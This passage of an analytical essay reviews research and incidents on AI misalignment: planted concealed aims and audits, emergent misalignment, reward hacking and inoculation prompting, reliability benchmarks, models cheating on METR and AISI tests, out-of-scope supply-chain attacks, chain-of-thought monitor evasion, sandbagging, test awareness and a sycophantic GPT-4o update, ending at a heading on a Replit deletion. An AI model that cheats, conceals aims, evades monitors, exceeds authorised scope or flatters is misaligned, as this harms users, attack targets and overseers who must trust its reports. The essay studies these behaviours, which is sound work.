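Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that described about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate or for answers that end with a film recommendation. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left five of them out. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

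The finished model also exploited the five biases they had left out, which it had encountered only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

In ordinary use, the model looked competent and slightly odd. In one conversation, it explained photosynthesis sensibly, gave its efficiency both as a percentage and as odds, and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked about the odds, the version from before the last stage of training attributed them to the biases of reward models, while the finished version replied that it simply found the format helpful.

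Three of the four teams in Marks and colleagues' study discovered the model's aim. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, but the result is what one would expect if conversation alone reveals little about a well-concealed aim.

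The replication supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues had found that the original model sometimes revealed its concealed aim when they had it write the user's side of the conversation (1.2% of attempts) or continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person (11.4%). Both methods almost never worked on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a pattern in the replica's internal activity that appeared where it was exploiting a bias, but they already knew what to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the pattern would have helped a team that did not. They measured how often the model exploited biases and how often it confessed, but not its general skill, so the experiment does not show that the model was exactly as capable as one without the concealed aim.

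A larger experiment gives a better idea of how often audits succeed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of the same Llama model. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, and each of those versions was trained not to confess in two ways, making 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation.

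When the auditor could only chat, its ten guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents (83% to 87%), but gave only a modest improvement on models that had learned from example conversations. That improvement largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

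Tools for looking inside the network helped less than the success of Marks and colleagues' teams might suggest. They raised the auditor's success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, and made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. One reason is that the auditor often failed to use the tools or to draw the right conclusion from the results. A more capable auditor might do better. But unlike someone auditing a model before release, this auditor knew there was something to find, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed.

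### Narrow training with wide effects

Marks and colleagues chose the aim they planted, whereas Betley and colleagues (2025) produced bad behaviour that they had not put in the training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or arguing for the eradication of humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not behave like this, so extra training in programming alone could not explain the change. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

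The effect is real but less common than the most striking answers suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study's best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models twice each, only the very large models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it both times. Three others showed it once.

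Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training, which allows a comparison between copies with equal skill and different behaviour. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned to write insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, but its answers to unrelated questions were not significantly worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. By the end of training, they were 4.4 points worse on a ten-point scale. The model's score on the coding task would not have shown this change.

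Schreiber and Goldstein find this reassuring, because developers can stop training early. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping early is useful, but developers have to know when to do it. In the DeepSeek run, the task score had already reached its maximum at step 8, so only a separate test of the model's behaviour could have shown when to stop.

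Stopping early doesn't always work either. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. None could learn 90% of it and stay aligned. Some of the test questions were about safety and harm, though, so a model could do badly on them just by doing what it had learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in Schreiber and Goldstein's further tests, stopping early removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

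A more basic worry about these experiments is that extra training can damage a model, which may then give alarming answers because it has become less capable, not because its aims have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual method cannot reliably distinguish these two causes. Another language model grades the answers, and the result depends on which model does the grading and on the score cutoff for misalignment.

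Domingues and colleagues therefore built a test that measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of harmful training data, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, which is fairly strong evidence that the harmful answers cause the increase, rather than the extra training itself.

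They also found that models with almost the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways. For example, one might deceive people while another gives them dangerous advice. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one run and not in the other, so some of the differences between particular models may be due to chance.

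### Learning to cheat on tests

Few developers would train a model on insecure code, but many train models to write programs that pass automatic tests, and these tests often have loopholes. For example, a program can exit with the signal for "success" before the tests have run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned such tricks in some of the environments the company used to train its products. They first told the model about the loopholes, in its prompt or through invented documents, and then rewarded it for passing the tests.

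The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other situations too. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. Ordinary safety training rewarded good answers in conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks that it carried out on its own.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. A model trained this way still cheats, but the misbehaviour mostly does not spread. One explanation is that the model otherwise generalises from "I am doing something bad" to "I am a bad model", and the prompt removes the first step.

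Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly because they lacked Anthropic's model and training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could get its role expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One model did this in 65% of trials but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of its answers on three other tests. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became significantly less misaligned.

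Golechha and colleagues also found that some of the original tests counted inability as bad intent. The graders had marked garbled text as scheming and evasive answers as misaligned, so the researchers replaced those graders with one that flagged only clear cases. One test required the model to decode a simple cipher before it could misbehave, and most of the open models got 0%, the best possible score, apparently because they couldn't read the message.

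*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. The model was given 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the obvious way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models that received the same training with the loopholes closed did not. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Two models can therefore have the same skill at cheating and behave very differently elsewhere, depending on a sentence or two in their training prompts.

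Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from inoculation. But they tried each prompt in only one training run, on a small model, and with a setting they later suspected of reducing misalignment regardless of the prompt. Jose and Stastny ran each condition four or five times, so their result deserves more weight.

They also tried to achieve the same effect before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, and kept doing so when challenged in a debate, so interviews with it would have suggested that the documents had worked. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other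 model. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents had no effect, the probability that the four highest scores would all fall in this group is 1/126, or about 0.008.

Inoculation is limited because it leaves the unwanted skill in place and mostly changes when the model uses it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when a line in their prompt pointed to the loophole, and hardly ever after the researchers removed that line. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, other researchers have found that some prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. In another experiment, inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

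Other remedies can have a similar drawback. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common ones, such as adding examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to the training data, reduce emergent misalignment, but some of it can return when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger can itself be harmless. An evaluator who doesn't know it will get much the same results from a model with hidden misalignment as from one without any.

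### The objection that researchers planted the faults

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conditions that produced the fault. Marks and colleagues trained the concealed aim into their model. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the end of every training level and then moved it. Jose and Stastny told their model about the loopholes. A critic might say that such experiments reveal little about models whose developers are trying to build them well.

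The objection does little to weaken the claim that a system can be capable without having the correct aims. Kruel's version of the argument from competence was that a generally intelligent system *must* work as intended. One counterexample refutes a claim of this kind, no matter who built it or why. Kruel and Loosemore could fairly reply that they meant systems far more intelligent than a CoinRun agent. The language models are better counterexamples, since they can discuss what users want and still do something else, but they are not superintelligent either. The experiments do refute the idea that skill at a task, at the levels researchers have been able to test, guarantees the intended aim.

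A more serious form of the objection is that an artificial setting may create an effect that a realistic one would not, and this has happened. An earlier study claimed that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an attempt to repeat one of its experiments. The replicators saw reward hacking with roughly the original set-up. When they made the set-up more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared and training made the model's answers substantially more accurate.

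Golechha and colleagues answer the general objection by comparing their models to laboratory organisms. Biologists can learn about human disease from mice if the mice are similar enough to humans in the ways that matter. AI researchers have a harder job, because the dangerous systems they want to understand don't exist yet. Golechha and colleagues therefore recommend studying faults that could plausibly arise in ordinary training. By this standard, the experiments on cheating are more informative than the work on the concealed aim, since tests with loopholes are common and documents about cheating could easily end up in a model's training data. But Golechha and colleagues admit that their own training was not entirely realistic. For example, they did not mix their invented documents with ordinary text.

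Unlike natural faults, planted faults also let researchers measure how often an audit misses one, because they already know the fault is there. But success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows whether a fault that arose by accident would be more like the easy cases or the hard ones.

None of these experiments measures how often models acquire the wrong aims when nobody intends it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that two of 12 models consistently went wrong after training on insecure code, but this is not an estimate of the share of released models that have gone wrong.

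To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to study models that developers trained for ordinary purposes. Even clearly unwanted behaviour in such a model can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions the conjecture that this was goal misgeneralisation, but the reward may have favoured such answers. Langosco and colleagues could rule out this second explanation in CoinRun because they knew the game rewarded only the coin.

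## Whether reliability and alignment improve as models become more capable

Developers now replace their models with more capable ones every few months. Experiments on one or two models can't show whether each new model is also more dependable and better behaved than the last. To find out, researchers have to put many models through the same tests and see what changes besides the success rate.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

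Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which may have to search the web, work with files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the model works as an airline's customer service agent, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings or issuing refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. A wrong answer key lowers a model's score and also makes the model look overconfident, because answers that it is sure of and that are correct get marked wrong.

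Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and changed details such as the format of dates. They asked each model how confident it was in its work, and had another language model check the records for broken rules. From the results they calculated twelve measures: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety.

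### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of the result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when the model succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by ¼ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives the score for the task:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

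| Success rate on a task (p) | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also has an average success rate of 90%, but it will solve 90% of the tasks five times in a row. So a model with an average of 90% could have a rate of five successes in a row anywhere from 59% to 90%.

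Developers have started to publish figures for how often a model succeeds on every repeated attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that its November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate could be as low as 62.5%, if the model always fails the other questions, or as high as 91%, if it finds every question equally hard. An accountant supervising the model could learn which questions not to give it in the first case, but would have to check every answer in the second.

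Five attempts are rather few for measuring consistency. A model with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its expected score is 0.2. If the true consistency is C, the expected score from five attempts is 0.2 + 0.8C. This overstates the models' consistency and shrinks the differences between them by a fifth, though it doesn't change their order on average.

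A preprint of the study contained a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency. Several readers spotted it, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the version they presented at the 2026 ICML conference, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents usually took similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and the time and money they used could vary widely. Most models handled tool failures well, but merely rewording the instructions made many perform worse.

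Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. Their formula for consistency may also contribute. A model scores 1 on a task that it always fails, so as it improves from never solving the task to always solving it, its score falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1. A small model may therefore seem consistent because it fails many of the tasks every time, while a larger model that solves them some of the time will seem less consistent.

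The models' settings also differed. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users change the temperature. They tend to be newer, so some newer models kept a source of randomness that the researchers had removed from older ones. This difference can't explain everything, because the reasoning models were still generally more reliable than their counterparts.

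Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, was noticeably better in recent models. But a model that gets seven out of ten questions right and claims 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and the user still can't tell which three answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure discrimination, a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

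The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. That is a good reason, but the score therefore omits one of the things that improved most. Two of the three robustness measures, which together make up two ninths of the score, were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score. They show fairly clear progress in calibration and in following rules, but little in consistency.

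How far this applies to other work is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results. They also used a language model to judge violations, and its verdicts may be unreliable.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to the study, a weaker version of the argument from competence, is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that succeeds at every attempt is bound to be consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to the fairness argument that a classifier that never makes mistakes can't make more of them about one group of people than about another.

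Rabanser and colleagues accept that the objection is right for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that today's models fall far short of this on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If a model always fails on the same few tasks, its owner can find the fault or give those tasks to a person. The owner can't do this if the model fails on different tasks each time. A model can also be accurate on a benchmark but do much worse when the wording changes slightly. Rabanser and colleagues expect models to remain imperfect for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

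The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than the rest of the reply. A new benchmark doesn't make an airline's refund requests harder, so a company that uses an agent for one fixed job may find that more capable models do eventually become reliable at it. But this could take a long time. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 99% of them right still makes ten mistakes, and unless it is good at discrimination, the company won't know which ten to check.

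The objection is also limited to reliability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share, like a taxi driver who always takes the long way round.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, but a rise in these may reflect greater general capability rather than a separate improvement in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning, and with the amount of computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety, the practice the title refers to.

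Suppose a benchmark asks models to choose between a true statement and a popular myth. A model that knows more will do better, whether or not it is more honest. If ten models rank in the same order on this benchmark as on a general knowledge exam, someone who has seen the exam results learns very little from the benchmark.

Safety improvements can be real even when they correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may well give less dangerous advice, which helps patients whether the improvement came from safety research or capability research. *Safetywashing* proposes to define AI safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability. This seems a good rule for spending a research budget, since developers will pursue the other goals anyway, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether a system is safe, because it would ignore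 every kind of safety that capability improves.

The comparison dates from 2024, so the correlations may be different for today's models. But the same idea helps interpret the newer results on reliability. Calibration and rule-following mostly improved as models became more capable, so a good score on them partly reflects general progress. Consistency did not improve with capability in the same way, so a developer who wants a consistent model will probably have to work on consistency directly.

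### Random and systematic errors

A model's average error doesn't show whether the model keeps going wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. In the taxi example, the skilled cheat has high bias and the honest driver who keeps getting lost has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

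Suppose a machine has to pour 100 millilitres of water. An early version pours 104 or 128, with equal probability. Its average is 116, so its squared bias is 16² = 256 and its variance is 12² = 144, which gives an incoherence of 144/(256 + 144), or 0.36. A better version pours 99 or 107, also with equal probability. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 16, so its incoherence is 16/25, or 0.64. The better version is more accurate and varies less, but its incoherence is higher because its squared bias has fallen by a larger proportion than its variance. So when Hägele and colleagues report that a more capable model is more incoherent, the model hasn't necessarily become more erratic.

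Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, but that explained only part of the pattern. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. The same was true of the programming tasks.

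Larger Qwen3 models made fewer systematic errors (bias) and fewer inconsistent ones (variance). On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of small models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less systematic, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

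Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers but does not change the bias. This helps with exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with others.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, this is partly good news, because a system that can't act consistently toward one goal would have difficulty carrying out a long plan against its makers. It would also mean that capability alone doesn't make a system reliable, which agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' findings on consistency.

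One reason to be cautious about the conclusion is that bias on an exam question is not the same as a wrong goal. A model that has learned a false date for a battle will give that date every time, so its answers will have high bias without reflecting any goal. The experiments are therefore better evidence about mistakes than about goals.

The other reason comes from Hägele and colleagues. They divide bias further, into a part caused by the model departing from its training objective and a part caused by the objective departing from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was not significant in their tasks, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer. They worry that where the objective is faulty, the second part will come to dominate, because greater capability would reduce the other errors towards zero and leave this one in place. The dirt-dumping robot vacuum cleaner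 would dump dirt more consistently. Their results therefore give more reason to work on reward hacking and faulty specifications, which they also recommend.

### One model with three time horizons

All these comparisons assume that evaluators know how capable each model is. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that it could not measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without first deciding how to treat cheating.

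METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

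METR (2026) gives three estimates for Sol:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A model's measured time horizon can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating, even if the model's behaviour is the same. Suppose that a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating. Its 50% time horizon would therefore seem to be below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

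The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, comes closest to measuring how often the model will do the job properly, which is what a customer wants to know. It may underestimate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get the reward by any means. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating could give misleading results, because a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For Sol, discarding them also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide confidence interval.

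METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the task's goal. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they often did not admit it. Any capability score that gives credit for such attempts will rise partly because of behaviour the evaluators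 didn't want.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

METR found Sol's behaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably have detected worse ones too. But METR said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than Sol. On more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also used what it had learned from an earlier security incident to build a test with difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against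 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI also found Sol roughly three times as likely as Astra to misrepresent its capabilities.

Later that month, AISI reported nearly the opposite. It had put the models through simulated security tests with clear limits on what they could attack, and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope clearer.

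One explanation is that the tests measure different things. OpenAI's programming tasks resemble ordinary work, most of which presumably gives a model little reason to break the rules. AISI's tests made breaking them tempting. A model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in a few, much as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did equally well on ordinary pictures but differed on pixelated ones.

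Skill also matters. The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(succeeds, if attempted)

If a new model attempts half as many attacks as the old one but is four times as likely to succeed, it will complete twice as many. Astra is far more skilled at attacks than Sol. In a later test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol never did. (The network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.) GPT-5.5's record of no completed attacks may therefore be partly due to lack of skill. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, though, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities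 in general at a higher rate than the other two models.

Astra behaved better than Sol and GPT-5.5 in one respect, because it often asked for permission before it attacked and they never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra might have misunderstood authority more than disregarded it, but the difference would matter little to someone whose software it attacked.

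The main weakness of AISI's test is that Astra may have detected that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents.

Astra's attacks also show a limit of dividing errors into bias and variance. Variance here measures how randomly attacks occur across runs, but a model that rarely starts an attack can still pursue it quite coherently. If a completed attack counts as 1 and no attack counts as 0, the right result, Astra's average is 0.292. Its squared bias is then about 0.085 and its variance is 0.292 × 0.708, or about 0.207, so variance makes up about 71% of its error. For Sol, the share is about 94%. On this measure, both models look more like a hot mess than like agents with a wrong goal, simply because they completed attacks in fewer than half of their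 runs. Yet an attack of this kind involves a long series of steps towards a single result, which in some cases include creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

### Fewer flags and weaker monitoring

OpenAI's results also give some support to METR's worry about hidden faults. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

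The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors catch it. Suppose Sol received 100 flags and Astra 50, but the monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Each model would then have seriously misbehaved 125 times. There is no evidence that detection fell this much on ordinary tasks, and OpenAI points out that it found evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade. OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better in everyday programming is therefore probably right, but the improvement may be smaller than the drop in flags.

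OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of Astra that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Greg Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI's recent models support his point. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 models, which include Sol, were more capable than GPT-5.5 but also more inclined to go beyond what the user intended, though they rarely did so. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra then reversed this trend.

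GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also broke into AISI's simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security. Alignment showed no matching improvement. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, says it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

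In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that similar alignment scores for an older and a newer model mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems harder as models improve. The scores alone don't establish this, but since the newer model seems to recognise more tests as tests, its unchanged scores are weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour. To find out whether alignment stayed the same, OpenAI would need evidence from settings the newer model can't tell apart from real use.

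## What failures of deployed and tested systems show

Researchers arranged for the faults to appear in the experiments on concealed aims and cheating. The four incidents below, from April 2025 to September 2026, provide a different kind of evidence because the developers were trying to build systems that worked as intended. OpenAI has published long accounts of two of them, while the evidence for the other two comes mostly from one customer's posts and from the press. In each case, the fault could lie in the specification, the training, the testing or the safeguards around the system, or in several of these.

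### The flattering GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that ChatGPT users relied on for tasks ranging from programming to personal advice. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

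The tests before the release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, as well as an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users. User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring made the problem clear within two days of the release, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

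The written specification was right, but the model's behavior also depended on its training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals and combines the scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

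A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 70% and user approval 30%, and a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9, so the candid answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Three teams then each make a change that shifts three percentage points of weight from the main signal to approval. The candid answer still wins after one or two of these changes, but after all three the flattering answer wins by 6.56 to 6.44, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

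Testing should have caught this in the combined model, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. Both a more flattering model and a more helpful one would be expected to do well on those ratings.

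The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' doubts. That seems right for this release, but a general rule is harder to state, because testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI's explanation of the training fault is also tentative, and the exact fault is much less well established than the fault in the testing. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem only to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later statement, OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment". Neither statement mentions an experiment in which OpenAI removed the new signal and retrained the model.

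### The Replit deletion

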